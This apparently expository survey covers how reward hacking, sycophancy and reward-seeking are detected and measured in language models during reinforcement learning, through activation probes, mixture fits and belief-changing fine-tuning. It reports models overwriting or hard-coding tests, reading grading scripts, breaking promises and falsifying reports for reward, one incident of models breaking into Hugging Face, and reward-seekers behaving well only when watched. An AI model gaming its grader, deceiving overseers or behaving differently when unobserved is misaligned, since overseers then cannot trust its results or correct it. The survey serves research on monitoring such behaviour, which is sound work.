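The early estimates were low because the steered openings talk about exploiting the grader from the start, while the model often reached exploits without such reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, and the model seemed to have arrived at them by accident. By checkpoint 44, only about 17% of exploits lacked such words. A low estimate early in training is therefore not evidence that a model rarely hacks.

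The estimate's trend was more informative. For each kind of exploit, the researchers measured how steeply the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. With two checkpoints, a randomly chosen case that passed 10% had, 90% of the time, a steeper slope than a randomly chosen case that didn't. With three checkpoints, the slopes separated the two groups perfectly. Directly tracking the probability of sample exploits predicted the outcome no better than chance.

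This was an easy test, as the researchers acknowledge. Of the 10 cases that stayed below 10%, eight came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test was mostly whether slopes could be used to distinguish two kinds of training data. In a reinforcement learning run, hacks that spread would come from the same data as those that don't. The trend was also rough. Across all exploits, the estimate fell about a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose.

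### Asking the model about known hacks

A model may be able to explain a hack before it uses the hack often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether such explanations give an early warning of hacking. They used GRPO to train language models on programming problems whose tests could be exploited in three known ways. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of hacked solutions and asked it whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how it got past them. The warning score is the fraction of solutions for which the model's answers showed a clear grasp of all three points, as judged by two other language models.

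In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score passed 0.35 around step 124. Around step 164, the hacking rate reached 25% and stayed there for a second evaluation. This 40-step lead depends on the choice of both thresholds, and it overstates the extra warning from the questions because a developer could have detected hacking long before it reached 25% of rollouts.

A comparison of checkpoints with similar hacking rates is more convincing. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low warning scores and 37% for those with high scores. The answers seem to contain information that the current hacking rate doesn't. But "fewer than 5%" covers both 0.1% and 4%, so measuring the current rate more precisely might have explained part of the difference.

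The questions also detected a remaining tendency to hack when the model rarely hacked in ordinary rollouts. Around step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% of rollouts to 3%, but the warning score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A mixture fitted to the model's rollouts just before they restored the flawed tests would have given hacking a weight near zero.

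This approach needs examples of the hacks in advance. Beigi and colleagues used only three known exploits, so if a model found a fourth, questioning it about those three might give no warning.

### Do internal signals come earlier?

Several researchers have looked for warnings in a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it processes text. Beigi and colleagues found that the abilities they were studying became detectable in the activations four to seven steps before they appeared in the model's answers. But they used a checkpoint from step 200, when hacking was already established, to learn what to look for. Anyone monitoring a live run would need to get that information from an earlier run.

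Monitoring can also aim to detect reward hacking earlier within a response. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three language models on data with different proportions of hacking examples. They trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of a harmless version from those of a version trained only on hacking, then applied it to the versions in between. Its average score generally rose with the proportion of hacking examples, so it is a rough internal counterpart of a mixture weight.

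The hacking signal was strongest near the start of the Llama model's reasoning and then faded, whereas in the Qwen model it grew toward the end. A monitor might therefore be able to stop the Llama model before it gave its answer, but would have less time to stop Qwen. Neither result shows that activations reveal hacking earlier in training.

Two studies look for signals shortly before a hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tests whether activations predict that a coding agent's next action will be a hack, and finds that peaks in the signal are more useful than averages. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studies an internal state linked to a task going badly. This state gets stronger as failed attempts add up, and it precedes the hack. The researchers identified it without using any examples of hacking, so it might help detect exploits that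 nobody has listed.

In a small GRPO experiment with arithmetic problems, reading the model's activations detected reward hacking no better than checking its answers. The half-billion-parameter model never discovered by itself that the grader accepted a particular wrong answer as well as the right one. After the researcher put that wrong answer in the prompt as a hint and made the problems harder, the model went from never copying the hint to always copying it in about five training steps. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, separated hacked from honest responses almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was 100% accurate. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was 0.565, barely better than chance (0.5).

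These results are compatible because they involve different hacks and different kinds of warning:

| Study | Hack | Signal | What the signal comes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Overwriting tests | Simulation based on smaller runs | The whole training run |
| EleutherAI | Known flaws in graders | Trend in the estimated rate | A rate above 10% later in fine-tuning |
| Beigi and colleagues | Three ways to fool tests | Answers about fixed examples | Hacking in 25% of rollouts |
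| Wilhelm and colleagues | Varied examples from fine-tuning | Activations | The end of the same response |
| Arithmetic experiment | Copying a wrong hint | Activations | Nothing, since the copied answer is already visible |

When a program can check the output, as in the arithmetic experiment, probing the model's activations adds little once the response exists. Probes are more useful when the text looks innocent or the monitor has to act before the response is finished. Even then, they may not give early warning that hacking is increasing during training. Wu and Tang tracked an internal signal for taking shortcuts throughout training and found that it rose along with the hacking rate, not clearly before it.

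Hacking rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. Khalifa and colleagues count hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, while Deng and colleagues count them among all rollouts. If 20% of rollouts hack, 20% solve the problem and 60% fail, the rate is 50% by the first method and 20% by the second. The same checkpoint would therefore meet a 50% threshold by the first method but fall well short of it by the second.

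### Has anyone fitted all four strategies together?

No published study appears to fit honest, sycophantic, reward-hacking and memorizing candidates together in one reinforcement learning run. SimHack comes closest, since it tracks correct, hacking and other responses jointly, but it relies on labels and has no category for sycophancy. CHERRL plants only one bias per run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* covers test overwriting in a coding environment and sycophancy in a separate environment of medical conversations.

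It is therefore unknown whether a fit could distinguish the four strategies in practice. Hacking and memorizing may be especially hard to separate. In SimHack's second environment, a solution can earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem. One hack in that environment returned stored answers for three inputs and 0 for almost everything else. Deng and colleagues count this as hacking, but a memorizing candidate could predict it just as well.

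A first test could extend the test-overwriting environment so that users sometimes suggest a wrong solution and some training problems reappear with small changes that make the old answer wrong. Each unwanted strategy would then have its own diagnostic prompts, and researchers could check whether the joint fit gives each strategy the same share as measuring it separately.

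## Can the weights be put on motives instead of actions?

Even if a joint fit could separate all four strategies, its weights would still describe actions. Suppose two coding models both leave the tests alone, one because the user wants working code and the other because it expects a grader to catch any tampering. They give the same responses to ordinary prompts, so they get the same mixture weights. But the second model might tamper with the tests on a task it thought nobody would check.

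Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses four cases to separate reward-seeking from reward hacking. Whether a model is reward hacking depends on what it does, and whether it is reward-seeking depends on why, so it can do either without the other:

| | Acts on a belief about what earns reward | Doesn't think about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended action that earns high reward | Hard-codes answers to the tests after concluding that this will score higher | The boat-racing agent that circles a lagoon for points |
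| Intended action | Considers hard-coding, expects a grader to catch it, and solves the task instead | Simply solves the task |

A behavioral fit can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns.

Meinke argues that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight but misbehave when they predict that graders are absent or easy to fool. Meinke's example is an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Meinke's view, training surely hadn't rewarded that break-in, but the models had learned to pursue high reward, and this led them to break in.

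### Fitting weights to goals

One way to get closer to motives is to replace the candidate policies with candidate goals. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a formula that Yoon and colleagues used in 2020 to explain how people balance honesty and politeness. In each test, someone asks for an opinion on something they made, such as a cake. The prompt gives the true opinion of the person replying, from 1 to 5 stars, and the language model picks one of eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

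According to the formula, the probability of reply u when the true rating is s is

P(u | s) ∝ exp[ α · ( ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre ) ]

The three utilities depend on what a listener would infer from the reply:

- U_inf, for informing, is the log of the probability that the listener infers the true rating.
- U_soc, for being kind, is the average rating that the listener infers, since a higher rating is nicer to hear.
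- U_pre, for appearances, is the log of the probability that the listener thinks the speaker balances information and kindness in the proportion φ.

The weights ω sum to one, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the reply with the highest total utility. The speaker wants to seem purely kind if φ is 0 and purely informative if φ is 1, so φ must be low for a high ω_pre to mean a strong wish to seem kind.

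Murthy and colleagues counted how often a language model picked each reply for each rating, then used Bayesian inference to estimate φ, α and the three weights. They also asked the model which replies were literally true of each rating, because the listener's inferences depend on that.

A weight on a goal means something different from a weight on a policy. In a mixture of policies, each response can come from a single strategy. In a mixture of goals, every response reflects all the goals at once. As an invented example, take a one-star cake and three possible replies. "Terrible" has a utility of 3 for informing and 0 for kindness, "not amazing" has 2 for each, and "amazing" has 0 for informing and 3 for kindness. With α = 2, the probabilities are:

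| Reply | Informing only | Kindness only | Equal mixture of the two policies | Equal weights on the two goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 88% | 0.2% | 44% | 21% |
| "Not amazing" | 12% | 12% | 12% | 58% |
| "Amazing" | 0.2% | 88% | 44% | 21% |

A mixture of policies averages their probabilities, so no mixture of these two can produce the tactful reply more than 12% of the time. A mixture of goals adds their utilities, which favors a reply that does fairly well on both. A developer who fitted the two policies to a model that was balancing both goals would get a poor fit, and might look for a third strategy when the model was only compromising. Including a compromise among the possible responses helps show which kind of mixture describes the model better.

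### Goal weights during preference training

Murthy and colleagues tested whether the weights respond to a change in goals by telling models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI either to be informative or to make someone feel good. φ rose sharply when the models were told to be informative. When they were told to make someone feel good, φ and the weight on informing fell, while the weight on appearances rose. People's φ had also been higher when they were trying to be informative (0.49) than when they were trying to be kind (0.37), but the models' φ changed much more.

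On held-out data, predictions from the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. The formula therefore captures a real pattern in the models' choices. But random parameters are an easy baseline to beat, and a formula with different goals might have predicted the choices as well.

The researchers also suggest that sycophancy has its own pattern of weights, high on seeming kind and low on informing and being kind. The models showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good, but that doesn't establish that the pattern would reveal sycophancy learned in training. Murthy and colleagues propose testing this on models trained to be sycophantic.

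They then tracked the weights through preference training, which uses examples of better and worse responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two datasets, using both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), for a total of eight combinations. DPO learns from the pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

The largest shifts in φ and all three weights generally came in the first quarter of training. With evenly spaced checkpoints, most of the measurements would therefore come after most of the change. Some of the change may have happened before the first checkpoint, because every run began with supervised training on the preferred responses from the same dataset.

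The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Qwen put more weight on informing and less on appearances than Llama did with every combination of dataset and method. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on informing, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness. But neither dataset brought the two models to the same weights. A weight that is alarming in one model could be normal in another, so it makes more sense to compare a checkpoint with the start of its own run than with a fixed standard.

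### Why ordinary prompts can't separate some goals

Like policy weights, goal weights come from observed choices, so they can't distinguish goals that lead to the same choices. Let ω_U be the weight on what the user wants and ω_G the weight on what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a model with ω_U = 0.9 and ω_G = 0.1 responds just like one with those values swapped. A prompt can distinguish these motives only if the response the grader rewards differs from the one the user wants.

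The simplest way to do this is to describe the disagreement in the prompt. In one test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the user asked for an odd number while a block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, answered 4. But models can recognize such a prompt as a test, and in some cases they reasoned that they should side with the user because graders would reward that. Such a response looks loyal to the user even though the motive is reward-seeking.

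Højmark and colleagues therefore used fine-tuning to change what the model believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that treated an invented fact as true. One set described OpenAI graders that prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary loops. The documents described only what the graders preferred, because a model that read about other models using list comprehensions might copy those models.

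Changing one belief at a time was misleading. In an early experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership on documents about a fictional EU regulation that favored list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply, so it used list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, mentions that the fine-tuning might instead just make list comprehensions more salient to the model.

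Their solution was to fine-tune two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader wants style f and the user wants the opposite, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants f, user wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, user wants f)

where R is the share of responses that use style f and logit R is its log-odds. Both copies read equally about each style, so the extra attention to list comprehensions should largely cancel.

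In terms of goals, let b be the log-odds of style f when nobody has a preference, and d the utility of giving either party the style it wants. The log-odds of f are b + αd(ω_G − ω_U) in the first copy and b − αd(ω_G − ω_U) in the second, so

gap = 2αd · (ω_G − ω_U)

The gap doesn't depend on b, the model's own taste in code. A positive gap means the grader has more weight than the user, but it doesn't show the size of either weight. If the model recalled the documents better, d would be larger and the gap would grow even if the weights stayed the same.

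### Testing the measure on known motives

To test the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favored the party it had learned to please. But on the other three kinds of coding task, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, though less than the original model had. The measure was therefore right about the direction of the change, which suggests that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its level.

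The measure also gave sensible results for two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. The researchers compared the grader with the other parties and found that the average gap in the use of list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned. Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, but training that reinforces reward hacking seems able to increase reward-seeking.

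### Grader preferences during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control. They averaged the results over 14 kinds of coding task.

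The gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints in all three comparisons that involved the grader. Comparisons between the other parties changed little. The rise was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a task that required a promise to a supervisor, and it was smaller and less certain on two other tasks.

The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In this test, the model can finish only by using a tool that it has just promised never to use. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They ran this test on the earliest and latest checkpoints, with about 300 responses per copy:

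| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That honesty would depend on the grader continuing to reward it. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

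Better recall of the documents could explain the growing gap. The steady results for the other parties don't rule this out, because better recall multiplies every gap, and a gap near zero stays near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation, along with longer reasoning and several others, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise. Reward-seeking therefore seems the most likely explanation for this run, but the evidence comes from only one run of one model.

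The measure also doesn't show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model could value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid changes to its other goals. Either motive would produce the same gap while a grader was present.

Reading the model's reasoning takes less work, but it can miss the change. On separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting mentions would hardly have distinguished them. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

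### The same test on OLMo 3

In December 2026, vigji, a participant in the AI safety course ARENA, repeated the test on OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect found in o3 did not appear.

The two models had some training in common. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes using a variant of GRPO to train on coding problems, with rewards based on running test cases on the model's program. Rewarding a model for passing tests is therefore probably not enough to produce a measurable rise in reward-seeking.

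But differences between the models could explain the results. OLMo 3's reasoning models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and may be less able to work out how a grader works. They also had less opportunity to learn about graders if they only wrote programs that a separate system tested. By contrast, some o3 checkpoints often searched for the grading script and read it.

OLMo 3 also went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before its reinforcement learning. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measured how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. These mentions became more common during supervised fine-tuning, collapsed during DPO and became more common again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled their frequency in the 32-billion-parameter model. But a model can notice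 a test without changing its behavior to please the grader. The run may also have ended before noticing tests had much effect on what the model did.

Another explanation is that the test worked less well on OLMo 3. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that gave reliable results. They warn that a new model may show no effect either because it isn't reward-seeking or because the setup doesn't suit it. Documents about OpenAI's leadership, for instance, may mean little to a model from another developer. The original Kimi K2.5 had an average gap of only 2 points, so small gaps aren't unique to OLMo 3.

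A useful check would be to train a copy of OLMo 3 to hack its tests and then measure the gap again. If the gap rose, as it did in Redwood's models, the lack of an effect under ordinary training would be much stronger evidence that this training hadn't made OLMo 3 a reward-seeker. For now, the o3 result suggests that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, and the OLMo 3 result is a reason not to assume that it always does.

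### What the extra information costs

Developers can learn things by changing a model's beliefs that they can't learn by fitting its ordinary behavior, however many responses they use. This information would also help them make training decisions. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, gives the example of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that hacking is allowed so that it connects hacking with following instructions instead of with seeking reward. Puria warns that the method might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to the environments where developers use the prompt. The hacking rate in those environments would look the same either way, but the gap between the grader and the user might differ.

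Fitting weights to motives takes far more computation than fitting them to behavior. For each o3 checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 models, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, on about 20 million tokens of documents each. At about 300 responses per model on each of the 14 kinds of task, the total is roughly 150,000 responses per checkpoint.

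A developer could test one style and one pair of parties with two fine-tuned models and 600 responses. The standard error of the gap would be up to 4 percentage points, so the gap would have to rise by about 17 points between checkpoints to exceed three standard errors. Fine-tuning adds noise too. When the researchers repeated one run five times, the results spanned up to 6 points, even though the runs shared most of their documents. This small version could easily have detected the 62-point rise in the o3 promise test, but it would be poor at detecting reward-seeking as it begins.

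The results also describe fine-tuned copies of the checkpoint, not the checkpoint itself. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but didn't broadly compare the copies with the original models on unrelated tasks. More capable models may detect that their beliefs were altered and hide how they would otherwise behave.

For these reasons, a developer would probably run a behavioral fit at every checkpoint and change the model's beliefs at only a few. Waiting for the hacking weight to rise before changing beliefs would be risky, because a reward-seeker that expects to be caught may not hack at all. Changing beliefs on a fixed schedule, starting early in the run, would avoid that problem.

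## When does the fit give a wrong answer?

A behavioral fit can't separate motives that lead to the same responses, and it can also misdescribe the responses. Collecting more rollouts reduces sampling error but usually doesn't reduce errors in the candidates, the prompts or the labeler, so a wrong weight can have a narrow confidence interval.

### Weights that no amount of data can determine

Weights are identifiable if only one set fits the data the developer could collect. They aren't identifiable if two candidates always predict the same responses. With four candidates, the weights can be unidentifiable even when all four candidates are clearly different.

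In an invented example, a developer uses two types of prompt, questions with a wrong hint and training problems changed slightly so that the old answer is wrong. A faulty grader accepts the hinted option on the first type and the old answer on the second, so the reward-hacking candidate usually gives those answers.

| Candidate | Follows a wrong hint | Gives the old answer to a changed problem |
|---|---|---|
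| Honest | 5% | 5% |
| Sycophantic | 90% | 5% |
| Reward-hacking | 90% | 90% |
| Memorizing | 5% | 90% |

An equal mixture of the honest and reward-hacking candidates follows 47.5% of the hints and gives the old answer 47.5% of the time. An equal mixture of the sycophantic and memorizing candidates does the same, so behavior on these prompts can't show whether the hacking weight is 0.5 or zero.

None of the four candidates is a blend of the other three, so checking for that isn't enough. The candidates must be linearly independent, meaning that no blend of some of them matches a blend of the rest on all the prompts used. With two or three candidates, the two conditions are the same.

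This result is classical. *Estimation of quantum finite mixtures* (2009) credits the statistician Henry Teicher with the necessary and sufficient conditions for ordinary mixtures, and *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) cites Yakowitz and Spragins's 1968 theorem on linear independence. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), Garg, Wu and colleagues prove it for the case where the components are known and only their shares have changed. Their example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.

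Because the four weights sum to one, the developer only has to estimate three of them. Each type of prompt with a yes-or-no outcome supplies one equation, so the developer needs at least three types. Adding tasks with a test file that only the reward-hacking candidate edits would solve the problem in the example.

If a third type of prompt isn't available, the developer can still report a range for the reward-hacking weight. The hint questions determine the combined weight of the sycophantic and reward-hacking candidates, and the changed problems determine the combined weight of the reward-hacking and memorizing candidates. If both totals are 10%, the reward-hacking weight could be anything from 0% to 10%.

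A test on the starting model might not reveal this ambiguity. If the model is entirely honest, only one set of weights fits, because adding any other candidate would raise at least one of the two rates. The ambiguity appears once the model starts to mix strategies, which is when the developer most needs the answer.

Weights can also be identifiable in theory but very hard to estimate. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) measures this difficulty by the smallest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between any blend of some candidates and any blend of the rest. If this distance is 0.02, the developer could move half of the total weight from some candidates to others and change the predictions by only 0.01. The distance depends only on the candidates and prompts, so the developer can calculate it before training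 and replace prompts that separate the candidates poorly.

### A strategy missing from the list

Suppose a developer fits only the honest and sycophantic strategies, which follow wrong hints 5% and 90% of the time. Each question has four options, D is always right, and the wrong hints are spread evenly over A, B and C. The model answers honestly in 70% of its responses and picks A regardless of the question in the other 30%, so it is never sycophantic.

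Responses from the always-pick-A policy match the hint a third of the time by chance, so the total share of responses that match it is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 1/3, or 13.5%. The basic formula then gives a sycophancy weight of (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85, or 10%, when the true weight is zero. If the habit of picking A grew during training, it would look to the developer like a steady rise in sycophancy.

Splitting the questions by hinted option exposes the error:

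| Hinted option | Responses that follow the hint | Fitted sycophancy weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.5% | 34% |
| B or C | 3.5% | −2% |
| All | 13.5% | 10% |

A sycophantic model would follow the hint about equally often whichever option the hint named. With 200 responses for each hinted option, the gap between the rates of 33.5% and 3.5% is more than eight standard errors, so noise can't explain it. Asking each question with two different wrong hints, as Soubki and colleagues do, would also have prevented the mistake, because a habit of picking A appears under both hints and cancels out.

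More data doesn't remove this kind of bias. If a share λ of the responses comes from a strategy that isn't on the list, Lecestre proves that, with high probability,

C · (error in the weights)² ≤ λ + sampling term

The constant C depends on how well the candidates are separated. The sampling term shrinks as the number of responses grows, but λ does not. The bound is still somewhat reassuring because it is the same whatever the missing strategy does, so a rare one can cause only a limited error if the candidates are well separated. But the bound applies to the squared error, so if the missing strategy is 100 times rarer, the limit on the error itself is only 10 times smaller. This is a weak guarantee for a developer looking for a weight of 1% or 2%.

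Comparing groups of prompts reveals a missing strategy only if that strategy treats the groups differently. Grouping prompts by hinted option is an obvious choice, but nobody can try every possible grouping. Some psychologists include a catch-all category for people who follow none of the listed strategies, but this helps only if the category's predictions differ from those of the listed candidates.

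### When style outweighs strategy

When a developer fits the full text of long responses, small differences in wording can outweigh the evidence about strategy. Suppose the sycophantic candidate follows a wrong hint with probability 0.90 and the honest candidate does so with probability 0.05. A response that follows the hint then favors the sycophantic candidate by a log likelihood ratio of log(0.90/0.05), or 2.9 nats (units of natural logarithm). If the honest candidate predicts the model's style better by 0.05 nats per token, the style difference cancels that evidence after 58 tokens and is more than eight times as large by 500 tokens.

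The weights could also change because responses got longer. Reinforcement learning often lengthens a model's reasoning, and every extra token adds to the advantage of the candidate whose style is closest to the model's.

The best remedy is to fit decisions, such as the chosen option, instead of text. If the mixture describes whole responses, the same weights describe any summary of them, so discarding the wording doesn't bias the estimate. Garg and colleagues make this argument for mixtures in general and add that a well-chosen summary is easier to fit from a limited sample. The candidates must still be linearly independent once their responses are summarized. For instance, a summary that recorded only whether the tests passed could make honest and hacked solutions look the same.

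Style can also distort the candidates. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

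The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again, so the apparently lasting cure had depended heavily on a length difference unrelated to safety. A developer could make a similar mistake by fine-tuning one candidate on long honest answers and another on short dishonest ones. The two sets of examples should therefore match in length and format.

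### The same average from different behavior

A model that always hacks on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest has a hacking weight of 10%, and so does a model that hacks a tenth of the time on every prompt. The developer would want to respond to them differently. Something about those particular prompts probably sets off the hacking in the first model, so fixing the tasks might be enough, whereas the second model has a general tendency to hack.

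One rollout per prompt can't distinguish these cases, but two can. The first model hacks in both rollouts on 10% of prompts, and the second does so on only 1%. In general, if μ is the average hacking rate and ρ is the correlation between rollouts for the same prompt,

probability that both rollouts hack = μ² + ρ · μ(1 − μ)

The correlation is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

Real cases may fall between these extremes and need more rollouts. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that 2m − 1 samples per group are enough to identify any mixture of m components, and that 2m − 2 sometimes aren't. Here each prompt is a group, and the components are kinds of prompt with different hacking rates. With two kinds of prompt, the developer needs three rollouts for each. An invented pair of models shows why two may not be enough:

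| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a high hacking rate | 20% of prompts, at a rate of 50% | 10% of prompts, at a rate of 70% |
| Hacking rate on the other prompts | 0% | 3.3% |
| Average hacking rate | 10% | 10% |
| Prompts where both of two rollouts hack | 5% | 5% |
| Prompts where all of three rollouts hack | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Prompts where none of ten rollouts hack | 80% | 64% |

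With three rollouts per prompt, the developer would need about 300 to 400 prompts, or roughly 1,000 rollouts, to separate the models, even if they compared how often none, one, two or all three rollouts hack. With ten rollouts per prompt, a few dozen prompts would be enough. The usual advice to use more prompts and fewer rollouts for each is right for estimating the average hacking rate, but wrong for finding out how that rate varies across prompts.

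*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies the same idea to correct answers. It models the variation between questions with a beta distribution, fitted to ten samples for each of 1,400 questions. A developer could fit the same kind of distribution to hacking rates. It would show how much the rate varies between prompts, but not what the high-rate prompts have in common.

The developer has to change the prompts to find that out. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) put 23 language models in 11 environments where they could act in ways people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down.

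The researchers varied 12 features of the environments independently, including whether the model had a stated goal and whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the log-odds of the behavior, with a separate baseline for each combination of model and environment. Goal instructions, goal conflicts, explicit warnings against misbehavior and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. A developer could use the same design to let a mixture weight depend on a few chosen features, which is more informative than using one weight for all prompts and more stable than using a separate weight for each prompt.

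The fitted weights depend on the choice of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a behavior has a probability only relative to some distribution of prompts, so changing the prompts changes what the developer is measuring. The same candidate policy can correctly have a weight of 5% on difficult coding tasks and 1% on ordinary ones.

Choosing prompts because they produced the behavior creates a further bias, which Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose a model hacks 2% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. The developer samples ten rollouts for each and keeps the prompts with at least one hack, which leaves about 183. The hacking rate in those prompts' rollouts is 11%, but only because the developer dropped the prompts without hacks. If the model's behavior hasn't changed by the next checkpoint, the rate on the same prompts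 will be about 2%, and hacking will appear to have fallen sharply. The developer can avoid this by choosing prompts with one set of rollouts and estimating the weights with another.

### Candidates that go out of date

A model's skills improve during training, but a fixed candidate's don't. If the honest candidate miscalculates as often as the starting model did, the fit will expect too many accidental matches with the hint later on. This can hide a real rise in sycophancy:

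| | Start of training | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Honest responses that match the hint by accident | 5% | 1% |
| True sycophancy weight | 0% | 4% |
| All responses that follow the hint | 5% | 4.6% |
| Fitted weight, assuming the original 5% | 0% | −0.5% |
| Fitted weight, using the current 1% | 0% | 4% |

The model follows fewer hints than before, although 4% of its responses are now sycophantic. The developer can correct for this by asking the same questions without hints at every checkpoint and counting how often the model picks each wrong option.

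Unwanted strategies can change too. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that powerful models, starting with OpenAI's o3, used much more sophisticated reward hacks than earlier models did. A candidate policy built from an early checkpoint's crude hacks could miss the more sophisticated hacks that appear later.

A single outdated candidate can distort all the weights. When the candidates are inaccurate, Lecestre's bound on the squared error includes a term for the least accurate of them, and collecting more responses doesn't shrink that term.

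One solution is to rebuild the candidates from the current checkpoint, for example by instructing it to answer honestly for one and to cheat for the other. But if the checkpoint already hacks, its "honest" version may hack too. Suppose 20% of its ordinary responses contain a hack, and instructing it to be honest only cuts this to 10%. If the reward-hacking candidate hacks 90% of the time, the fitted hacking weight is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%. If the honest candidate never hacked, the weight would be 22%.

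The developer should check the rebuilt candidates against labeled responses before using them. It also makes sense to fit both the old and the new candidates at the checkpoint where the new ones replace the old, because the difference between the two estimates shows how much of any jump comes from the new candidates and not from the model.

### Labelers that work better on some tasks

A labeler can be accurate overall but perform poorly on the tasks that matter most. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-hacking examples from 11 public datasets and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 responses. The two best models with complete results were over 93% accurate.

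Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools. On these, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. But the weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, labeled these two datasets more accurately than the others. The datasets also differ in their tasks, types of hack and labeling methods, so length and tool use may not fully explain the differences in accuracy.

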